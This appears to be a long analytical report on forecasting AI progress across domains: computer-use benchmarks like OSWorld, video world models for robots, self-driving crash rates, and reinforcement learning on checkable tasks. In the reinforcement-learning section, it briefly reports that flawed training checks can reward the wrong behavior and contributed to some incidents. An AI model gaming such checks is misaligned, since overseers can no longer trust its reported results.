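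Computer use could trail software by a steady two years simply because both improve at the same rate, so the delay doesn't show that progress in software predicts progress in computer use. The main computer-use benchmark was only a year old when METR made its comparison, so it was too early to check whether surges in software progress were followed by surges in computer use two years later.

### The domains nobody measured

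METR's sample also probably favored domains where AI was advancing. People who build benchmarks tend to choose problems that models are about to make progress on, because a test isn't much use if every model scores zero on it for years. Benchmark tasks are also cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models to do them. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its benchmarks hardly cover the skills either job needs.

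So the finding that no domain was stagnating may reflect which domains have benchmarks more than AI in general. Applying a four-month doubling time to an ability nobody has measured would be risky.

Progress in chess was a poor guide to progress in other domains. Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chess programs had reached time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, according to an Epoch AI essay from spring 2025. The link between chess ratings and human time is speculative, but chess programs clearly became very strong long before AI could do an hour of office work. Even other games took much longer. According to METR, computers surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019.

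METR studied hardly any domains with short time horizons, so it could not tell whether these domains would catch up with software, improve at the same rate or stagnate. Computer use has since provided the best test of this question.

### OSWorld from 12% to 86%

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop, using ordinary programs for spreadsheets, email, web browsing and image editing. A task might be to center the title of a document or remove the subtitles from a video. The agent received a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both, and wrote commands to move the mouse or press keys. A program then checked the final result. The best agent completed 12% of the tasks, while computer science students who had not seen them before completed about 72%, taking a median of 112 seconds per task.

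Epoch AI put the best score in spring 2025 at 42.5%, by UI-TARS-1.5, a model ByteDance trained to operate screens. The tracker gentic.news lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% in September 2025. R&D World (2026), which collected results from the developers' own documents, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%.

These scores give a rough estimate of how computer-use horizons grew. The estimate uses METR's slope and METR's correction for human failures, but assumes that every task takes the median time. The first software horizon in the table is extrapolated backwards using METR's seven-month doubling time.

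| Date | System | OSWorld score | Implied computer-use horizon | Best software horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | 16 seconds | about 17 minutes (trend) | 63 |
| Spring 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 1.8 minutes | about 50 minutes | 28 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 4.7 minutes | 2 h 17 min | 29 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% | 20 minutes | about 12 hours | 36 |

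Over the two years, the computer-use horizon doubled about every four months. The gap between it and the software horizon may have narrowed in the first year, although GPT-4's score is so low that its horizon is very uncertain. After spring 2025 the two horizons grew at about the same pace, so computer use did not catch up.

A forecaster in spring 2025 could have predicted the April 2026 OSWorld score fairly well without looking at software. OSWorld's first year implied doubling every 4.3 months, which predicts a score of about 80%. Using METR's four-month rate for software gives about 82%. Both are close to the actual 85%, and the difference between them is too small to matter. The software trend was still useful because it had lasted six years, which made it easier to believe that OSWorld's one-year-old trend would continue.

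Epoch AI had been more optimistic, expecting OSWorld scores above 85% by the end of 2025. Scores passed 85% about four months after that. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already passed the human score in March 2026, with 75%.

Passing that score means less than it seems to. The students were unfamiliar with some of the programs, and some of their tasks were ambiguous or broken. The tasks also changed in July 2025, when XLANG Lab, which created the benchmark, released a revised version called OSWorld-Verified after addressing more than 300 problems. Epoch AI later reviewed the benchmark and found that about another 10% of the instructions had changed since that release. Fixing an impossible task raises scores even if models have not improved. The 2024 tests also stopped agents after 15 actions, while many later ones allowed 100.

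The benchmark can no longer measure progress among the best models. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, so a score near 90% may be close to the practical maximum. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, barely above Mythos Preview's score in April. The best specialized agent system scored 90.2%.

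### What held computer use back in 2024

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and blamed inaccurate mouse clicks, which they found in more than 75% of them. An agent would often describe a sensible plan and then miss the button. It might click again in the same wrong place until it ran out of actions, or open an unrelated program and get lost.

Bad aim does not seem to have been the main limit, because agents that didn't have to judge positions by eye still failed most tasks. Xie and colleagues gave models a text description that listed each item on the screen with its coordinates. With this description, GPT-4 completed 12.2% of tasks, about twice the best result from screenshots alone (5.8%). The GPT-4 agents that completed only 14% of WebArena's tasks also read the pages as text.

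An inaccurate click may not be why an attempt failed, because the agent could have gone wrong later anyway. Xie and colleagues found that the models also lacked knowledge of the software. One agent, asked to reduce a picture's brightness, couldn't identify the right menu and tried options at random. Claude 3 Opus treated a double-click as a way to select a file rather than open it.

Changes that people hardly notice also made the agents fail much more often. On 28 tasks that the agents usually did fairly well, moving or shrinking the windows, or covering the screen with irrelevant programs, reduced their success by roughly 60 to 80%.

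Task length was a smaller problem. On tasks that took people less than a minute, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images) succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 85% for people. Because it failed most of these short tasks, errors that build up over many steps were not mainly what held it back. Its limit was different from those that stop software agents on day-long projects.

### Hour-long work on a screen

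*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced a much harder successor in June, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times longer than its predecessor's. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the policy, collecting receipts from email, matching them with bank charges and finding missing employee details in an old report. A new message may arrive halfway through and change what the agent has to do.

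The program that grades each task runs about 27 checks on average. The strict score counts only tasks that pass every check, while the partial score gives credit for each check passed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but on the new benchmark its strict score was 20.6% and its partial score was 54.8%.

Longer tasks should cause roughly that large a fall. Under the same assumptions as in the table, Opus 4.8's results imply a horizon of about 17 minutes on the old benchmark and 20 minutes on the new one. A forecaster who knew the old score and the length of the new tasks could have predicted the low strict score quite accurately.

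The agreement may be partly luck, because the assumed slope fits the new tasks poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14 to 18% of them, depending on how it used its tools. The curve would then predict success on 30 to 40% of half-hour tasks, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20 to 24% of the tasks that took people less than 45 minutes. No model shown completed any task that took people more than 163 minutes.

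Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the models tested and only 11% were easy. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use. If so, the true 50% horizon in June was probably shorter than 20 minutes.

Scores rose quickly over the following months. Steel.dev, which tracks results for computer-use agents, listed these among the best in late November:

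| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | only tasks that work offline |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own software for controlling the screen |

A strict score of 32% implies a horizon of about 40 minutes. Fable 5.1's score implies about 65 minutes, but it is hard to compare because the tasks were modified. METR's best software horizon was 27 hours by then, 25 to 40 times longer, and the real gap may be larger because the curve fits poorly. Computer use still lagged behind software, even though its original benchmark had little room left for higher scores.

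### What improved

Models became much better at reading a screen and clicking in the right place. In 2024, the best agent using only screenshots completed 5.8% of OSWorld's tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without a text description of the screen or a separate way to run code.

Clicking accurately is no longer the main difficulty, though. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item in a screenshot. Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it made about two thirds fewer errors. Its partial-credit score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, which removes only about a fifth of the missing credit, and some of that gain probably came from improvements other than more accurate clicking.

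Better vision was also not enough to make OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a better agent than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had an average partial score of 51% on tasks that required visual precision, compared with Claude's 44%. But Claude completed more tasks overall and did better when it had to recognize that it should stop and ask the user a question.

Better programming skills also raise computer-use scores, because agents can often use code instead of clicking. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the original OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types commands. For another 30%, a short script can replace much of the clicking. An agent asked to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet, for example, can edit the file with a few lines of Python. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs.

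So software and computer use are connected by more than similar growth rates. A model that gets better at coding can complete more of the office tasks that code can handle. But using code sometimes fails. In one task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying data and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

Training on screen tasks probably also mattered, but it is hard to say how much. UI-TARS-1.5, the leader in spring 2025, was a specialized model, while Fable 5 is a general one. That could mean that general reasoning has become more important than specialized training, or that developers now train their general models on plenty of screen tasks. OpenAI credits Astra's gains at professional work partly to "targeted training for professional environments".

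The newer agents' failures look much more like those of software agents on long projects. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that the newer agents lose track of instructions, overlook messages that arrive during the work, guess when they should ask, and submit results without checking them. They spend less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes. Raising the step limit alone didn't help GPT-5.5, whose strict score was about the same at 150, 300 and 500 steps.

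The limit on computer use has therefore changed. In 2024, agents could get much better at software tasks without getting better at clicking, so their progress was weak evidence about computer use. By late 2026, a method that helped agents remember instructions or check their work should improve both software work and computer use. The software trend is now a better guide to computer use than it was when METR first compared them, even though the growth rates have hardly changed.

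Some difficulties remain specific to screens. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up advertisement moves around a hotel booking page. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot and correctly works out where to click, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. A person closes the pop-up without thinking. Software agents rarely face this problem, because files don't usually change while the agent decides how to edit them.

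## Video generation, robots and self-driving cars

A robot constantly faces something like that moving pop-up, because people walk past, cups slide and traffic keeps flowing while it works out its next move. Predicting the next few seconds would help, and a model that generates video learns to do roughly that. Engineers can build a video model into an agent, so progress in video generation might cause progress in autonomy, whereas image generators improved alongside agents without being part of them.

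### How a video model can act as a simulator

An ordinary video generator continues a scene in any plausible way. An agent needs to know what will follow a particular action, so researchers give the model that action as an extra input. The result is a world model, which estimates

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1}, \dots, o_{t},\, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the camera shows at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken then. A program can feed each prediction back in with another action to predict the results of a whole sequence of movements without making any of them.

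An agent can plan with a world model by predicting the results of many possible movements. It carries out the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal, then looks at the real scene before planning again. Researchers can also train an agent inside the model by reinforcement learning, without the risk of breaking anything. Some newer robots instead predict a video of the task going well, together with the movements needed to do it.

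Researchers still have to test the agent in the real environment. If the model wrongly predicts that a loose grip will hold a cup, an agent trained inside it will learn to grip loosely. Errors can also build up as predicted frames become the input for later predictions.

### What Sora and Veo 3 could do

In February 2024 OpenAI announced Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of realistic video from a text prompt. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) argued that making such models larger was a promising way to build simulators of the physical and digital world. In its announcement, OpenAI called simulating the real world an important milestone toward general AI.

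In OpenAI's examples, a painter's brushstrokes stayed on the canvas and a man left bite marks in a burger. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated footage of the game, with a player who moved plausibly. But glass didn't shatter correctly, food didn't always change when someone ate it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

These examples are weak evidence about autonomy. Users could prompt Sora with text, pictures or video, but not with a robot's movements, and OpenAI did not report that any agent had planned or trained inside it. A video can also look right but be wrong about something a robot depends on, such as how far a gripper has to close.

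*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on 62 kinds of visual task outside its training, from outlining objects to solving mazes. The researchers gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, then checked the eight-second video it produced. For 78% of small mazes, at least one of ten videos showed a correct path. Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier, reached 14%.

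As in the image bet, ten attempts is generous. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model with a one-in-seven chance of success on each attempt would solve 78% of them within ten attempts. Veo 3 also failed to plan how to get a sofa through a small door or to show how to fold laundry. On puzzles about reflected or rotated objects, it did worse than random guessing.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested no robots, so their results show fast progress in predicting scenes rather than acting in them. Some of the solutions may have come from a language model that rewrites users' prompts before Veo, the video model, receives them. The researchers suspected this for Sudoku, but they found that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the pictures.

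### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, learned to play Minecraft without playing the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) started with 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse movements and key presses. They trained a world model to predict the next frames from earlier frames and actions, then trained it to imitate the players' actions and to predict when a player would complete a task. Finally, the agent practiced inside the world model's simulation of the game, where reinforcement learning favored actions that led to predicted rewards.

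The researchers then ran Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which requires about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The comparison agent started from Gemma 3, a Google language model that accepts images, and learned only by imitating the recordings.

| Goal | Dreamer 4 | Agent based on Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | over 90% | lower |
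| Iron pickaxe | 29% | 11% |
| Diamond | 0.7% | 0% |

Learning to predict video seems to have taught the network something useful for acting. An agent that started from the world model and only imitated people did better than the one based on Gemma 3, although Gemma's developers had used far more data and computing power. Practice inside the world model then improved the results further, especially on the harder goals.

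This is weaker evidence that video models can plan far ahead. During training, each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.997. At 20 steps per second, a reward one minute away counted for less than 3% of its full value, and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to a diamond. The world model could take in only the last 9.6 seconds of play.

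An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had already found diamonds after 100 million steps of practice in the real game. Dreamer 4's advance was to learn entirely from recordings, which would be valuable for robots because an untrained robot can damage itself or hurt someone.

### Planning a robot's movements

Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 applied a similar idea to a real robot arm. Its developers first trained a network on a large collection of online video to predict an abstract summary of the missing parts of a scene, rather than every pixel. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), they then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network, which predicts how an action will change that summary.

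To use it, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The program looks for the actions that minimize

$$\mathcal{E}(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

Here $z$ summarizes the current camera image, $s$ is the position of the arm, $P$ is the predicted summary after the actions, and $z_{\text{goal}}$ summarizes the photograph. The program samples 800 possible actions, keeps the best and samples new ones close to them. After ten rounds the arm makes the best movement found, and the program starts over with a new camera image.

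The robots worked in two labs that did not appear in the training data. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that converts camera images directly into movements, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box, even though its developers had trained it on more than a million recorded robot movements. There were only ten attempts per task in each lab, but the gap is too large to be mostly luck.

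The researchers also planned movements with Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA trained on 20 million hours of video. It never completed the pick-and-place task with either object. Each movement took four minutes to plan, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, so the researchers tested only a tenth as many possibilities with Cosmos. This was also the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and others might do it better. Still, V-JEPA 2 did better without producing watchable video, so the visual quality of a model's video may not indicate how useful the model is for robots.

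As in Minecraft, people had divided the task into smaller goals. The robot received photographs of two intermediate goals, one showing it holding the object and one showing the object near its destination, and switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. Without these photographs, it would have had to plan further ahead. Prediction errors build up over longer plans, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

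### Robots that follow a predicted video

DreamZero, which NVIDIA presented in February 2026, is the strongest evidence that better video generation can make better robots. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from a 14-billion-parameter video generator and trained it on about 500 hours of recordings in which people remotely controlled a two-armed robot. They trained a separate version for a one-armed robot on public data.

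DreamZero predicts the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the movements that would produce it. After the robot moves, the system replaces the predicted frames with real ones from the camera, so errors in the video don't accumulate.

The researchers compared it with two leading vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5. Such models turn images and instructions directly into actions, without modeling what those actions will do (*DiffWAM*, 2026). Both had already learned from thousands of hours of robot data. All the tests took place in unfamiliar surroundings. The "progress" score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

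| Test | DreamZero | Best model not built on video |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, familiar tasks, progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two arms, new tasks, progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One arm, new tasks, progress | 49% | 33% |
| One arm, new tasks, completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The new tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces. In 40 attempts each, one model succeeded nine times and the other five, a difference that could easily be chance. The differences in progress are more convincing because they appear on both robots.

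Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in the video it generated, because the robot carried out whatever movement the model predicted, even a bad one. A smaller version, with 5 billion parameters, generated more visual errors and made 21% progress on simple tasks, compared with 50% for the full version trained in the same way. The researchers conclude that better video models would directly produce better robots.

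That conclusion is plausible, but a larger network may also be better at working out movements from video. A better test would compare an older and a newer video model of the same size in the same robot system. If the robot succeeded more often with the newer model, the gain would be hard to explain by anything except better video prediction.

DreamZero's advantage was also smaller when researchers collected enough practice data. After 33 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations and 40 hours of table-clearing demonstrations, it did about as well as the best competitor on those tasks but was still clearly better at packing fruit. Progress in video generation should therefore matter most for tasks a robot has never practiced.

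Progress in video generation has so far helped much less with long tasks. DreamZero's visual memory covers about six seconds, so a robot using it could get very good at individual movements and still forget which cupboard it had already emptied. Ye and colleagues expect long jobs to require either a much longer memory or a separate planner.

Later work has examined which part of a video model is useful. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a planner did better when it tested its proposed actions in a world model than when it carried them out directly, even though the researchers had warned the direct version about common mistakes. But *TAPESTRY* (2026) reports strong results from a video model that produces no video while controlling the robot. A robot may therefore benefit from what a network learned about motion during video training, even if the network generates no video during use.

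### How close robots are to people

By early 2026, robots could do some narrow jobs reliably but still couldn't do many ordinary ones. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, collected the best results they could find.

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | over 99% | similar |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | about 60% |
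| Sorting packages for an hour | about 95% | about a quarter |
| Folding jeans | 75% | a tenth or less |
| Cooking a simple meal or assembling IKEA furniture | only parts attempted | unknown |

Many of the figures come from companies' own demonstrations. The napkin robot's 24-hour run is also very different from a 24-hour software task, because the robot folded more than 850 separate napkins, about one every 100 seconds, and a badly folded napkin didn't affect the next one. If a single failure had ended the run, the robot, at the same success rate, would have had only a 50% chance of folding about 115 napkins in a row.

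Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer to new objects and places. A robot that can open a lock with a key may have practiced on that same lock. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, has demonstrated a robot folding unfamiliar clothes in a new home, but such evidence is rare. In *SAPS* (2026), π0.5 picked up and placed an object in 50% of attempts, closed a drawer in 25% and opened a cabinet in 5%.

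Only some leading companies use video generation to control robots. Rivière and Denain name 1X as one that does, while Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind build on models that interpret images and text. Robots could therefore improve quickly even if video generation stalled.

*RoboDyna* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks involving moving objects, compares AI with people more directly. Twelve people with a background in robotics controlled the robot arms remotely and succeeded in 50.2% of attempts. The best AI policy succeeded in 14% under the same conditions. When the people could act on the scene without controlling the arms in detail, they succeeded in 77.1% of attempts.

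### Data, reaction time and hardware

Even skilled people failed about half the time when they had to work through the robot's arms. The arms reduced success most when timing mattered. On tasks that required predicting an object's path, people succeeded 67% of the time without the arms and 27% with them. A robot with a perfect video model could predict where the object was going, but its arm would still have to get there in time.

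On other tasks the arm is good enough and the AI is the problem. In the *SAPS* tests, the same robot's average success rate on the three tasks rose to 98.3% when a person could correct π0.5 as it worked. Some jobs are physically impossible with the equipment available. For example, Physical Intelligence gave up on turning a dress shirt right side out because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

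Video models take longer than most policies to choose a movement, although they have become much faster.

| System | Time to compute the next movements |
|---|---|
| Cosmos | 4 minutes |
| V-JEPA 2 | 16 seconds |
| DreamZero, unoptimized | 5.7 seconds |
| DreamZero, optimized | 0.15 seconds |
| TAPESTRY | 0.08 seconds |

These times are not strictly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and some compute several movements at once. DreamZero reached 0.15 seconds on two expensive data-center chips, while TAPESTRY ran on consumer hardware. But the change matters in practice, because a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 150 meters in 5.7 seconds and 4 meters in 0.15 seconds. Software agents rarely have to react this fast, so progress on them gives developers little reason to shorten these times.

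Recordings that include a robot's actions are still scarce, as they were for Gato. Video models help most directly with this shortage, because they can learn how objects move from videos without recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues tested this by training a model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but including the actions for only 100 of those hours. Those 100 hours provided 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of how accurately the model predicted the effects of actions, and all of the benefit on another.

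Robots may also be able to learn from videos of people. Ye and colleagues recorded 12 minutes of people doing nine tasks that were new to DreamZero. With this footage added to its training, DreamZero's average progress on those tasks rose from 38% to 54%, although chance could explain the gain. If the effect is real, an enormous supply of existing video could become useful for training robots.

### Driving and very rare failures

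Self-driving cars have progressed much further than household robots. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company adds about 50 million driverless miles per quarter.

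Crash rates are a more useful measure of driving ability than miles driven. In an independent study covering about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own figures are more favorable. The company claims its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the claim covers 271 million miles and cautions that the result depends on the method of comparison.

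In the independent study, human drivers completed 99.9996% of miles without a crash. If a car failed as often per mile as the napkin robot failed per napkin, it would crash about every 170 miles. To match human drivers, it would have to become roughly 1,500 times more reliable, which takes ten or eleven doublings. At the 20-month doubling time that METR estimated for Tesla's system, that would take more than 17 years. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a car that seems to drive well in a demonstration can be many years from driving safely on its own.

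Tesla's and Waymo's records aren't directly comparable, because METR counted takeovers for Tesla, while the Waymo studies count crashes with nobody at the wheel. If Tesla had kept improving at the same rate after METR's July 2025 estimate, its cars would have gone about 75% further between takeovers by November 2026. Over roughly the same period, the longest measured time horizon on software tasks rose from about two hours to as much as 27 hours, although METR had changed the tasks.

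A low average crash rate also doesn't guarantee that a car can handle unusual situations. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Generated video might help, because developers could use it to produce many versions of situations that cars rarely encounter. But it can't explain how driverless taxis became possible, because Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, more than three years before OpenAI unveiled Sora.

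### Moravec's paradox

People often explain the slow progress of robots with Moravec's paradox, the claim that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s.

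Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both extremely well without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and on this view it only seems difficult because people haven't had long to get good at it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has properly tested the paradox. If it were reliable, forecasters could predict which abilities AI would gain next from how hard they are for people. Testing it would require a fair sample of all tasks, but researchers mostly discuss the ones they find interesting and ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

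This selection could create the whole pattern. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each kind: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Across all 400, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for AI. But someone who looked only at the 200 tasks in the last two groups would find a perfect inverse relationship.

Household robots still struggle with things that children can do, and Narayanan's objection doesn't show that the paradox is false. But the paradox can't explain why some of those things are so much harder for robots than others. Crossing a room and picking up a glass are both trivial for most people, yet robots are far better at the first. Rivière and Denain have a more useful explanation. A robot can be 10 centimeters off course as it crosses a room without harm, but the same error would make it miss the glass.

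Forecasters also can't use the paradox to predict how long a hard problem will stay hard. Computer vision was one of its standard examples until deep learning brought a sudden improvement around 2012. Narayanan warns that a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics, and that people who rely on the paradox would be unprepared for it.

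## Mathematics, code and work that is hard to check

AI models improved suddenly at mathematics and programming in late 2024. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that its new model o1 solved 74% of the problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, on the first try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Models have since become much better at both mathematics and programming. Developers use the same method to train both abilities, so progress in one could help predict progress in the other.

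### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs a supply of problems and a program to check the answers. The program can compare the model's final number with the known answer in mathematics, or run tests on its code in software. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can run millions of them.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a widely used version of the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

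$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

It makes the steps in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely in future and the steps in the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model can therefore learn only from tasks it sometimes completes. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't repair mistakes. It will complete the task in about 0.5% of attempts, so if attempts are made in groups of eight, only 4% of groups will contain a success. If it gets 99% of steps right, 98% of groups will contain both successes and failures. Training on long tasks becomes productive rather suddenly, once a model is reliable at short ones. It is much easier to start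 with a contest problem, which needs no tools and takes a model minutes, than with a day-long software project.

This is a reason to expect mathematics to improve before agents do, as happened with o1. The odds of solving an AIME problem rose about 21-fold between GPT-4o and o1. In the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used, the odds of repairing a fault in SWE-bench Verified only doubled, with the success rate rising from 21% to 34%. The big gains in software agents came over the following year. A forecaster who saw o1's gains in mathematics and raised the expected growth rate for agents would have been more accurate than the forecast based on agents' past progress. But this is a single case, and the forecaster could have reached the same conclusion by learning how OpenAI had trained o1.

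Models also learn things from software work that they don't learn from contest mathematics. An agent can see an error message halfway through its work and try something else, so training can reward it for noticing and fixing its own mistakes. But if the check is flawed, training can reward the wrong behavior. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

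### Capability without lower loss

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning matters separately from model size comes from pretraining loss, which is a model's error at predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning therefore does not affect it (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 study of scaling laws.

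GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but 凤凰网科技 reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which would suggest that it is more capable, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

In 2026 the two measures diverged the other way. OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since the start of the year than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index from METR shows a matching speed-up. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, and that using it better can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. If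 they are right, the common cause behind the scaling laws of 2020 now explains only part of what models can do.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A jump in one competition's results could be a fluke. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up on four measures of capability, with data from about 2022 or 2023 onward.

Epoch compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted results that weren't used to fit them, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits past results better, even if progress was steady. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, added the next result and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Another option used separate straight lines for models that reason at length before answering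 and models that don't.

Progress might also seem to speed up just because companies release models more often. To guard against this, Epoch prepared the data in four ways, including using only record-setting models and filling in the days between releases. It also checked whether leaving out a single result changed which curve did best. Epoch calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

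| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | dozens of benchmarks | yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | mostly software tasks | yes |
| Combined mathematics index | contest problems and FrontierMath | yes |
| WeirdML V2 | short machine-learning programs | no sign of it |

On the three measures that sped up, the pair of straight lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It also couldn't isolate the cause, because within a few months developers had begun to train with more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and use more computing power on each answer.

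Here, unusually fast progress in mathematics coincided with unusually fast progress in agents, which passes the most demanding test of whether one ability predicts another. But the evidence is weaker than three independent measures would provide, because the Epoch Capabilities Index includes mathematics and coding benchmarks, and both it and the mathematics index count FrontierMath problems. There was also only one such speed-up, so nobody can tell whether the two abilities usually speed up together.

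WeirdML V2 is an exception even though it also tests programming. Models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its results best. If reasoning models had become better at everything, progress on WeirdML would probably have sped up too. Epoch suggests that developers have not concentrated on training models to work under such tight limits. It also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change in the trend.

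*WeirdML time horizons*, an independent analysis, converted the scores into time horizons and also found one steady trend, with the horizons doubling about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026. Language models estimated how long the tasks would take people, so the horizons themselves are rough. METR's horizons were growing faster by the end of that period.

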